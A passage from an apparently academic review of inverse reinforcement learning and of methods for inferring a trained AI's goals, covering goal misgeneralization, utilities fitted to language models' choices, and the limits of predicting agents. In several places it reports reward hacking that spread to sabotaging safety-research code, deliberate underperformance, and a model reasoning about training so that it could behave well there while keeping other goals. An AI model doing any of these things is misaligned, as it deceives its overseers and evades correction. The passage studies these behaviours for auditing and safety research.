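Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also found that small biases in the human model, chosen to do the most damage, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they proved that under further assumptions the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. They tested the theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

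Skalse and Abate dispute those assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the data best, which reward ambiguity usually rules out. Another is a technical condition on the likelihood, called strong log-concavity, and Hong and colleagues leave open whether it normally holds. Hong and colleagues also measure error by the numerical difference between rewards, so rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 count as very close even though they favour opposite actions.

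In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared specific biases, such as short-sightedness. They built each bias into a simulated agent by altering the equation that defines optimal values, then inferred the agent's reward using either the correct model of the agent or one that assumed it was noisily rational. The wrong model could mislead the observer so badly that ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior would have been better. With the right model, a biased agent could reveal more about its reward than a perfectly rational one. This suggests that an auditor should value an accurate account of an AI's faults even more than the AI having few faults.

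The observer also has to know what options the agent had. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), who showed that a wrong assumption about the available choices can sometimes be catastrophic for inferring rewards. For example, an auditor might conclude that a language model preferred not to search the web, when the model had never learned that it had a search tool.

### Learning the planner from systems with known rewards

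An auditor could try to learn the planner instead of assuming one. If several systems turn rewards into behaviour in the same way, and the auditor knows the rewards of some of them, they can train a model of the planner on those systems. They can then hold that model fixed and infer the rewards of the rest.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, using simulated grid-world agents with built-in biases such as overconfidence. They trained a neural network to predict an agent's actions from a grid and a reward. In one version, they knew the rewards for some of the grids and trained the network on those before inferring the others. In another, they knew none of the rewards, so they started by assuming that the agent planned almost optimally. They trained the network to imitate a nearly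 optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated planning, and this reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, the method would need some built-in knowledge of the likely biases. A modern network might approximate planning much better than their older ones did, but the misspecification theorems still don't guarantee that a small remaining error is harmless.

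Developers could collect far better data on AI systems than anyone could on people. They could train hundreds of copies of one network on different rewards, with everything else the same. A planner learned from those copies might fit another network with the same architecture and training data. It is less likely to fit a larger model, or one trained in a different way, because that model would probably make different errors. An auditor could test how well the planner fits new systems by holding back some with known rewards, but the test would only cover systems similar to those the developers had already trained.

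The labels are also a problem, because developers know the reward each copy was trained on but not the goal it learned. Suppose many of the copies trained to reach a door learned to go to red things instead. A planner fitted to this data would learn that a reward for doors produces movement towards red things. Given a new agent that heads for a red bucket, the method could correctly identify its training reward as a reward for doors, but an auditor who took that to be the agent's goal would be wrong.

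### What the training reward adds

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the standard demonstration of this gap in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran to the end of the level without going out of its way for the coin. Its abilities carried over to the new levels, but its behaviour no longer served the training reward. Placing the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels made this much rarer.

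An auditor who had read the reward code would have expected the agent to collect the coin. The training levels would have been more useful than the code, because they show that the coin was always at the right-hand end. The auditor could then have seen that a level with the coin elsewhere would distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the right-hand end". But an auditor can't list every such coincidence from the training records, because nobody knows in advance which features of a level a network will pick up.

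In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) pointed out that training for the highest average reward gives little weight to rare levels in which two goals conflict, so an agent can ignore those levels and still score almost perfectly. They proved that training to minimise the worst-case regret rules out this failure if the training succeeds. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. Two agents with the same reward function can therefore pursue different goals because their developers chose the training levels differently.

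In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained language models at Anthropic on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. In other runs, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, and it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same and the models exploited them in the same way, but changing the instructions changed how they behaved outside training.

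The training reward is evidence about an AI's goal, but it has to be combined with evidence about how training generalises. The 2026 study of goal generalisation across more than 100 training pipelines attempted to gather this second kind of evidence. If auditors had a reliable rule for predicting which of several coinciding goals a network will learn, they could use it to form a prior over rewards, which IRL could then update on the agent's behaviour.

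### Evidence from inside the network

Different pairs of planner and reward can predict identical behaviour in every environment, so no designed environment can separate them. But the networks that implement them may still compute different things. The model that scored 60 out of 100 may have lacked knowledge or given wrong answers on purpose. If its internal activity contains the right answer to most of the questions it gets wrong, lack of knowledge becomes a less likely explanation. If changing one internal variable makes it answer all 100 correctly, an auditor has evidence that no set of scores could provide.

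This still wouldn't prove that the model was aiming for 60%. A network might represent the right answer in one layer and lose it before the output. The auditor would also need to find the mechanism that determines which 40 questions the model gets wrong, and show that it responds to the score.

Researchers can recover some of what a network has learned about the world without inspecting its internals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal as an instruction. It proves that if such an agent is good enough at goals with many steps, its policy is enough to determine the transition probabilities of its environment. The paper's algorithm gives the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two ways, and the agent's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed. For instance, a maintenance robot might be told to either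 repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If it goes for the engineer, the repair is probably the harder of the two.

Suppose the agent can handle goals of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is never less than $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The error in each estimated probability $\hat P$ is then at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a true probability of 0.5, a perfect agent with goals of 51 steps gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the estimates also improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some of them. The method can't work for an agent competent only at goals it can achieve with its next action, because such an agent doesn't need to know the longer-term effects of its actions.

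IRL infers a goal from a policy and an environment, whereas Richens and colleagues infer the environment from a policy and a goal. They recover a model of the world, which the agent could use to pursue any goal. In their main theorem, it is also a model of the real environment, since an agent that succeeds as often as the theorem assumes must have learned how the environment works. To recover the agent's own beliefs, including false ones, they instead assume that its choices are nearly optimal according to those beliefs.

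That version could help with IRL, because an agent plans using its beliefs about the world. In the example with the coins, an agent that wrongly thought the passage was long would avoid the gold coin, and an observer with an accurate map would conclude that it didn't much like gold. An auditor could first recover the agent's beliefs from tasks with clear instructions, then use them in place of the real transition function. But this assumes that the agent pursues the goals it is given. A robot with a goal of its own might fetch the engineer because it wanted to leave the room, and the algorithm would infer that the robot believed the machine was hard to repair.

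## Does a trained AI pursue a reward function at all?

IRL would return a reward function even for a bottle cap, or for the corridor network that always steps right. So an auditor also needs to know whether describing the system as pursuing a goal works better than describing it without one. Most tests of this start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

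### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device description maps what the system observes straight to an action. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system takes the best action for it, apart from some errors. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

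Each probability on the right is an average over all the goals, or all the devices, that the observer considers.

The experiment used routes through a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, while an agent knew the whole map and aimed to reach one of the balloons.

| Route | Better description | How many times more probable it makes the route |
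|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | About 300 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 900 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 100,000 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and simple reactions would be unlikely to produce such a long trip.

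These odds depend on which goals and devices the observer allows. If a device can be any program, it can contain a planner and a goal, so the device description is never much longer than the agent description. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar argument to show that their degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any other. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting a program's running time as well as its length, which weakens the argument. Some systems would still be borderline. For a thermostat, the device description "heat when the room is too cold" and the agent description "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

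### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of odds. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a utility function predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. A utility function plays the same role here as a reward function. For a utility function $U$,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

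Here $\pi_\beta$ is the maximum-causal-entropy policy for $U$, $\beta$ sets how reliably the policy pursues $U$, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. Because the score uses the best $\beta$, a system can count as goal-directed without being competent, and doubling the utilities doesn't change the score.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, which makes $\pi_\beta$ choose the cheese 80% of the time too. The score is then

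$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random performance a negative score would separate the two.

If nobody knows the utility function, the observer takes the highest score over a set of candidates, so the result depends on which candidates are included. Suppose a mouse always goes right, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, so its score for cheese is 0. But if the candidates include utilities for the mouse's own movements, a utility for going right predicts its behavior perfectly, and the score is 0.69. With no restriction on the candidates, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some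 utility function predicts it perfectly.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards variables other than the actions. That wouldn't help with this mouse if one of the variables were its final position, because the position reveals which way it went. Language models have a similar problem, because their actions make up the text they produce. MacDermott and colleagues say measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful.

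Sensible candidates can also give a misleading answer. The researchers tested optimal policies in a 4×10 grid with a cliff, widening the rewarded area from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell because accidental success became easier. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares and so appeared to want only those. An auditor could therefore have confidently inferred a goal narrower than the real one.

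MEG can't reliably separate means from ends either. Suppose an agent's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, so that once the state is known, the actions give no further information about the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent's MEG score is then at least as high for the state as for the outcome.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, weren't fully goal-directed. This measure separates a lack of effort from a lack of skill, but the evaluator has to choose the goal first.

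### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

An observer can also ask a language model to choose between outcomes in the world. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating Earth. In each question, the researchers described two outcomes and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the outcomes.

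They then gave each outcome $x$ a normally distributed utility with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. This is single-step IRL, with the formula as its behavioural model.

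The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. The share of sampled triples that formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, fell below 1% for the largest models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the utilities were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in language models.

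Later studies also found a good fit. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covered all 10,296 pairs of 144 education scenarios and found that one utility function explained the choices well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models in four domains and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

This fit is more informative than the fit of the log-ratio reward, which exists for any pair of models. 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and 500 means and 500 variances could easily fail to predict the answers for all those pairs. But consistent answers don't have to come from preferences. A model with accurate population figures for every city would be just as consistent when asked which of two cities is larger.

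### Wording, order and forced choices

Critics object that a model's stated choices depend on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues address one part of this objection, the order of the options. GPT-4o chose "A" whether A was \$3,000 and B a car, or the other way round. But it consistently chose \$10,000 over the car, and the car over \$1,000. They argue that GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when it is indifferent but has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the utilities predict held-out choices much better.

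The averaging is reasonable, but the better fit doesn't show that the model is expressing indifference. A slight bias towards "A" in every question would produce the same pattern, since it would decide the answer only when the two options were nearly equal. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), phrasing prompts as commands seemed to strengthen the bias towards the first option.

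Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels and close paraphrases of the question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that answers were much less stable on the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Changing the prompt shifted OpenAI models' answers by 69 to 100 percentage points, and the study concludes that no wording is neutral. The two findings are compatible because a ranking of hundreds of outcomes can stay much the same even when the answer to one dilemma changes.

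Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing 16 values in the abstract. The models did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Excluding these answers brought the models' stated rankings closer to their choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained.

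Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether there is a single ranking to find. They tested seven open-weight models on two matters of taste or morality and two matters of fact. If a model prefers $i$ to $j$ and $j$ to $k$, and the noise is the same for every option, it should prefer $i$ to $k$ at least as strongly as it does in either of the other pairs:

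$$P(i \succ k) \ge \max\left(P(i \succ j),\, P(j \succ k)\right)$$

The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

A model can break the rule and still fit Mazeika and colleagues' formula, which allows a different variance for each outcome. Suppose the earlier example had a third outcome with mean 0 and variance 15.5. The best outcome would beat the second 84% of the time but the third only 69% of the time, even though both figures come from a single ranking. Their formula can't produce a cycle of majority choices, however, and Chawla and colleagues found one in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, the model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

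Chawla and colleagues explain such cycles by assuming that each model has up to five rankings and draws one at random for each answer. This often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. But the method also found several rankings for questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. That looks like confusion about Denver rather than a conflict of values, so the number of rankings doesn't prove how many goals a model has.

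### From choices to other behaviour

If fitted utilities describe goals, they should affect what a model does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Independent language models then compared the outputs without seeing the promise of funding.

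| Comparison | How often judges preferred the work with the first prompt |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort or not | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently do better work when told to, but promising an outcome they had ranked highly did not reliably change its quality. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that the preferences work as incentives. This is evidence against treating the utilities as general-purpose goals, but it doesn't rule out narrower goals, since a model might have an outcome as a goal and still always write as well as it is instructed to. The effect of harmful outcomes also shows that consequences can affect the models' behavior.

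Other studies found preferences that do carry over. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earns a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives the money. Zhou and Ackerman describe earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in dedicated preference questions than in strategic games. An auditor who estimated these weights from the questions alone would have overestimated them for the games.

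### A utility with a fixed structure

Restricting the utility function to a few meaningful parts is another way to keep it from fitting anything. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a model that cognitive scientists had developed for polite speech in people. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake and asks how it tasted. The language model learns the speaker's real opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The utility of a reply $u$ when the real opinion is $s$ is

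$$U(u;s) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\, U_{\text{inf}}(u;s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\, U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The three terms measure how well the reply conveys the real opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it projects the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants others to see. The researchers infer the weights $\omega$ using a Boltzmann model of choice.

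On held-out answers, the fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. Random weights are a weak baseline, and a fairer comparison would be a device description, which lists how often the model gives each reply for each number of stars. Better evidence is that prompts to be informative or kind shifted the weights in predictable ways, and by more than the same goals shift people's. In models that the researchers trained themselves, the weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. They also seemed to depend more on the starting model than on the feedback data or the training algorithm.

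The fixed structure makes the result easy to interpret, but the fitting procedure would return three weights for any set of replies. The weights can show which balance of honesty and kindness best describes a model's replies, but not whether the model weighs one against the other.

### The predictive view and the causal view

Whether these methods can find a real goal depends on what counts as a goal. On the predictive view, which Dennett defends, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps predict its behavior. On the causal view, a system has only the goals that it represents internally and acts on, even if other goals predict its behavior well.

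In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) formalise a version of the predictive view. They describe a system by the environment it supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The description is permissible if the system's policy maximises the probability of success in that environment. They prove that every system has at least one permissible description, though it may be trivial, and there are usually many. IRL normally takes the environment as known and varies only the goal, but this approach varies both.

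They also ask when a description singles out one system, meaning that no other policy would do as well. This is possible only for deterministic systems. A language model that samples its words isn't deterministic, so for any goal it pursues optimally, some other policy would do equally well. McGregor and colleagues see it as a strength that a system can have several permissible descriptions, because they treat goals as a perspective that an observer may choose to take. They take no position on whether a "true" agent needs something more.

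The two views agree about some systems and disagree about others.

| System | Predictive view | Causal view |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor network that always steps right | No need for a goal, since "steps right" predicts it as well | No goal, since it represents no outcome |
| Corridor network that seeks red things, seen only in the original corridor | "Reach the door" and "reach red things" are equally good | Only "reach red things" is correct |
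| AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without searching ahead | It wants to win | It wants to win only if something inside it represents winning and steers its moves |

Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo to show that it can be natural to describe even a purely reactive system as having goals. A mechanical description would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal about the system's behavior.

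On the predictive view, recovering an objective means finding a goal that predicts the system's behavior better, or more simply, than a goal-free description does, across the situations that matter to the observer. Several answers can be right at once, because rewards that differ only by shaping would be different ways of writing the same objective. Reward ambiguity would be a problem only where it led to different predictions. A drawback is that if "wants to pass but lacks skill" and "aims for 60%" predict the same answers in every situation, the view leaves nothing further to discover about the present model, even though the two descriptions would lead an evaluator to expect different things from a more capable successor.

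The causal view is stricter, because an auditor would have to find the part of the network that represents the outcome, change it, and show that the behaviour changes to match. In the corridor example, that could mean editing the network's internal record of where the red thing is and checking that the agent walks to the new location.

Some studies have begun to do this. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple predictors that use a network's internal activity, to estimate the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Arghal and colleagues used probes to look for information relevant to the goal inside their grid-world agent, before and after it reasoned. But a probe shows only that the information is there. A model could represent how desirable most people find an outcome and use this only to answer questions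 about it. That would also fit Zhou and Ackerman's result.

The causal view can also miss behavior that matters. A network might reliably bring about an outcome through thousands of separate habits, with no part that represents the outcome. On the causal view, the network would not have that outcome as a goal, but the outcome could be just as harmful as if it did.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's circumstances might help separate true goals from spurious ones, because a true goal should still predict the system's behaviour after the change. Such tests would bring the two views closer together, but the views would still differ about two networks that behaved identically in every situation if only one represented the outcome.

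## Is a goal that predicts held-out behaviour the right goal?

Nobody knows a trained AI's true goal, so an auditor can grade IRL by how well it predicts the AI's behaviour. The auditor fits a goal to part of that behaviour, uses it to predict the held-out part, and treats the score as a measure of how right the goal is.

There is a good case for judging a proposed goal by how well it predicts held-out behaviour. The score doesn't depend on the training reward or on what the developers intended, so "reach the door" would score poorly for an agent that walks to a red bucket. Some empty explanations would also score poorly. For example, a reward of 1 for each recorded action and 0 for any other fits the record perfectly but predicts nothing about situations outside it. Similarly, physicists accept electrons because theories that include them keep predicting the results of new experiments. And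 if having a goal just means that attributing that goal to the agent helps predict its behaviour, as Dennett holds, the score measures the right thing.

The held-out score can show whether a recovered goal is right only if four conditions hold, and any of them can fail. Different goals have to get different scores, the predictions have to depend on the goal, the held-out behaviour has to cover the situations the auditor is worried about, and the system has to behave in tests as it does elsewhere.

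### Goals that tie

A common score for predictions is the average log probability of what the system actually did:

$$S(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_R(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the policy that the behavioural model derives from the reward $R$, and $a_i$ is the action the system took in held-out state $s_i$. The reward affects the score only through $\pi_R$, so two rewards that lead to the same policy get the same score, however much data there is. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the policy unchanged, so a goal and its opposite can get the same score.

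Two rewards that tie in the test environment can predict different behaviour elsewhere. The agent that wanted only G and the agent that was indifferent between G and H, for example, behaved identically until the odds of reaching G changed. One could defend a tie as harmless if the two rewards always predicted the same behaviour, but a tie in the test environment doesn't establish that.

Rewards that make nearly the same predictions are also hard to separate. Suppose one reward predicts that a model will choose an option 60% of the time and another predicts 62%. If the first is correct, each choice increases its log probability relative to the second by only 0.00084 on average. An observer who started with even odds would need about 3,600 choices to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first.

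### Predicting without a goal

A good prediction score may have nothing to do with the goal. In the five-cell corridor, an observer could ignore goals and count how often the agent takes each action in each cell. With enough data, this tally approaches the agent's actual policy, and no prediction scores better on average than that policy. Predictions from a fitted goal can then at best match the tally's score.

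The goal may predict better than the tally when data is scarce, because it has fewer parameters to estimate. The tally has two for each of four cells, while the goal has only the door's position and $\beta$. The goal therefore summarises the agent's behaviour efficiently, but the agent may still not represent the goal.

Moving the door to cell 1 would be more informative. A door-seeking agent with $\beta = 20$ would then step left 86% of the time from cell 2. The fitted goal predicts this, while a tally from the original corridor gives a 4% chance.

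The auditor should therefore report how far the goal's score exceeds that of a goal-free imitator trained on the same data. This margin still depends on the imitator, because a large network trained to copy the agent in many corridors, with doors in different places, might also predict the left turn without being given a goal. Published tests often use much weaker baselines. For example, the study that applied IRL to gpt-oss-20b in a grid compared its predictions with random guessing.

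### Predicting choices after a change

Researchers usually choose held-out data at random, so it comes from the same situations as the data used for fitting. If an auditor collects 10,000 ordinary conversations and holds back 2,000, neither part is likely to show what the model would do if it could switch off its own monitoring. A high score on the 2,000 would be evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary conversations.

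*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an idealised agent's behaviour in familiar situations can reveal about its choices in new ones. It describes the world with a structural causal model, which has a rule for computing each variable from other variables and hidden factors. A change to the environment can replace one of these rules. For example, a drug might fix a patient's blood pressure at a certain level, regardless of what normally determines it.

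The AI has its own internal model of the world, which may differ from the real one. It chooses the decision that this model predicts will give the highest average utility $Y$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bellot and colleagues call the AI *grounded* if its beliefs about the results of every decision $d$ are correct in the original environment:

$$\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V)$$

$V$ stands for all the observed variables, $\hat P_d$ for the AI's beliefs about them after decision $d$, and $P_d$ for the true probabilities. This is a reasonable assumption for an AI that has learned by trial and error in that environment.

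The observer sees the same variables, including the utility, and sees what happens after every decision. The AI is *weakly predictable* after a change if at least one decision would be a mistake under every internal model that fits the observations, so the observer can rule it out. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

### The medical example

Suppose an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, simplified here to a marker that is either 0 or 1. Neither the AI nor the observer can see which of five equally common types a patient is. The AI's goal is for as many patients as possible to be healthy, and the observer knows this.

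The hospital then plans to give every patient a second drug that fixes the marker at 1. The table shows two internal models the AI could have, A and B. In the treatment columns, 1 means the patient ends up healthy.

| Patient type | Marker without the drug | Treatment 0, no drug | Treatment 1, no drug | Treatment 0 with drug, model A | Treatment 1 with drug, model A | Treatment 0 with drug, model B | Treatment 1 with drug, model B |
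|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the drug, the two models make identical predictions. Both predict that treatment 1 will work for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so an AI with either model prefers treatment 1. With the drug, an AI with model A still prefers treatment 1, because it expects that treatment to work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. An AI with model B switches to treatment 0, because it expects treatment 1 to work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

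Adding any number of held-out patients from the original hospital would not help, because both models would predict them equally well. The observer here knows the AI's goal exactly and still cannot make the prediction without knowing its beliefs. IRL is harder because the observer has to infer the goal too.

### When the observer can rule something out

The first theorem of Bellot and colleagues gives the exact condition. Suppose a change fixes some variable at the value $z$, and the AI sees information $c$ before deciding. For each decision $d$, let $q_d$ be the share of cases in the original environment with both $c$ and $z$, let $m_d$ be the average utility in those cases, and let $u_d$ be the share of cases in which the variable has a value other than $z$. The observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if there is another decision $d$ for which

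$$\frac{m_d\, q_d}{q_d + u_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\, q_{d^*} + u_{d^*}}{q_{d^*} + u_{d^*}}$$

The first fraction is the lowest utility the AI could expect from $d$ after the change, and the second is the highest it could expect from $d^*$. If the first is larger, the AI won't choose $d^*$. If no other decision passes this test, some internal model that fits all the observations makes $d^*$ at least as good as the alternatives.

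In the medical example, the AI has no information about individual patients, so both denominators are 1. The drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients whose marker was already 1, and the observations show how they respond. The AI could believe anything about how the other 60% respond. All of the 40% recover with treatment 1, so that treatment's expected utility with the drug is between 0.4 and 1. Half of the 40% recover with treatment 0, so its range is 0.2 to 0.8. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

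If 70% of patients already had a marker of 1, instead of 40%, and recovery rates in that group stayed the same, treatment 1 would be worth at least 0.7 and treatment 0 at most 0.65. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. With these recovery rates, the observer can make this prediction whenever the share is above two-thirds.

The theorem is therefore most useful when a change makes an already common condition universal. If the condition was very rare, the expected utility of every decision could be almost anything from 0 to 1. But auditors are often most interested in conditions the system has hardly ever encountered.

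Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the ranges, as long as it is grounded in all of them. Suppose a planned change sets blood pressure and diet to particular values, and 40% of patients already have both. The AI's beliefs about the other 60% are unknown. If the AI has also worked in a hospital where everyone followed that diet, and 80% of patients there had the planned blood pressure, the unknown share falls to 20%.

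Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The table shows how much better or worse the AI might consider treatment 1 than treatment 0, with positive numbers meaning better.

| What the observer knows | Possible advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| Original example: the AI is grounded and the drug fixes the marker at 1 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs are only approximately correct | −0.55 to 0.88 |
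| There is no drug, but 90% of patients in a new population have a marker of 1 | −0.56 to 1 |
| The AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the real measure in at least 90% of healthy cases | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Something will change how the marker behaves, but nobody knows what | −1 to 1 |

Every range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment in any of these cases. In the last case, the observed behaviour provides no information about the AI's choice.

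The case where the AI has its own idea of health is closest to IRL, because the observer doesn't know the AI's real utility. The range stays informative only because the observer knows how that utility relates to something measurable. Otherwise, the range would again run from −1 to 1.

This also makes failed predictions hard to interpret, because a test in a new environment measures the accuracy of the auditor's account of the AI's goal and beliefs together. An auditor might correctly infer that the medical AI wants healthy patients, assume that it has model A, and predict treatment 1. If the AI chooses treatment 0, the held-out score falls even though the auditor inferred the right goal.

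Some of an AI's beliefs may never affect its choices. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes a patient would have done equally well with the same treatment if the patient had belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. They prove that the AI's behaviour in its original environment can't show whether it believes its decisions are fair in this sense, so a score for predicting that behaviour can't show it either.

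### Systems that behave differently under test

A system that can tell when people are testing or training it may behave differently at other times. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report reasoning that could lead to this. In transcripts of standard tests, GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally considered that developers might use its outputs for training, even though the tests didn't mention training. For example, it sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

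The goals it was protecting seemed to be ones its developers would approve of. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that training didn't change its goals, and then pursue them later. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed from the model's attempts during reinforcement learning to work out how its developers would test and reward it. They recommend looking for such reasoning throughout training rather than only in the finished model.

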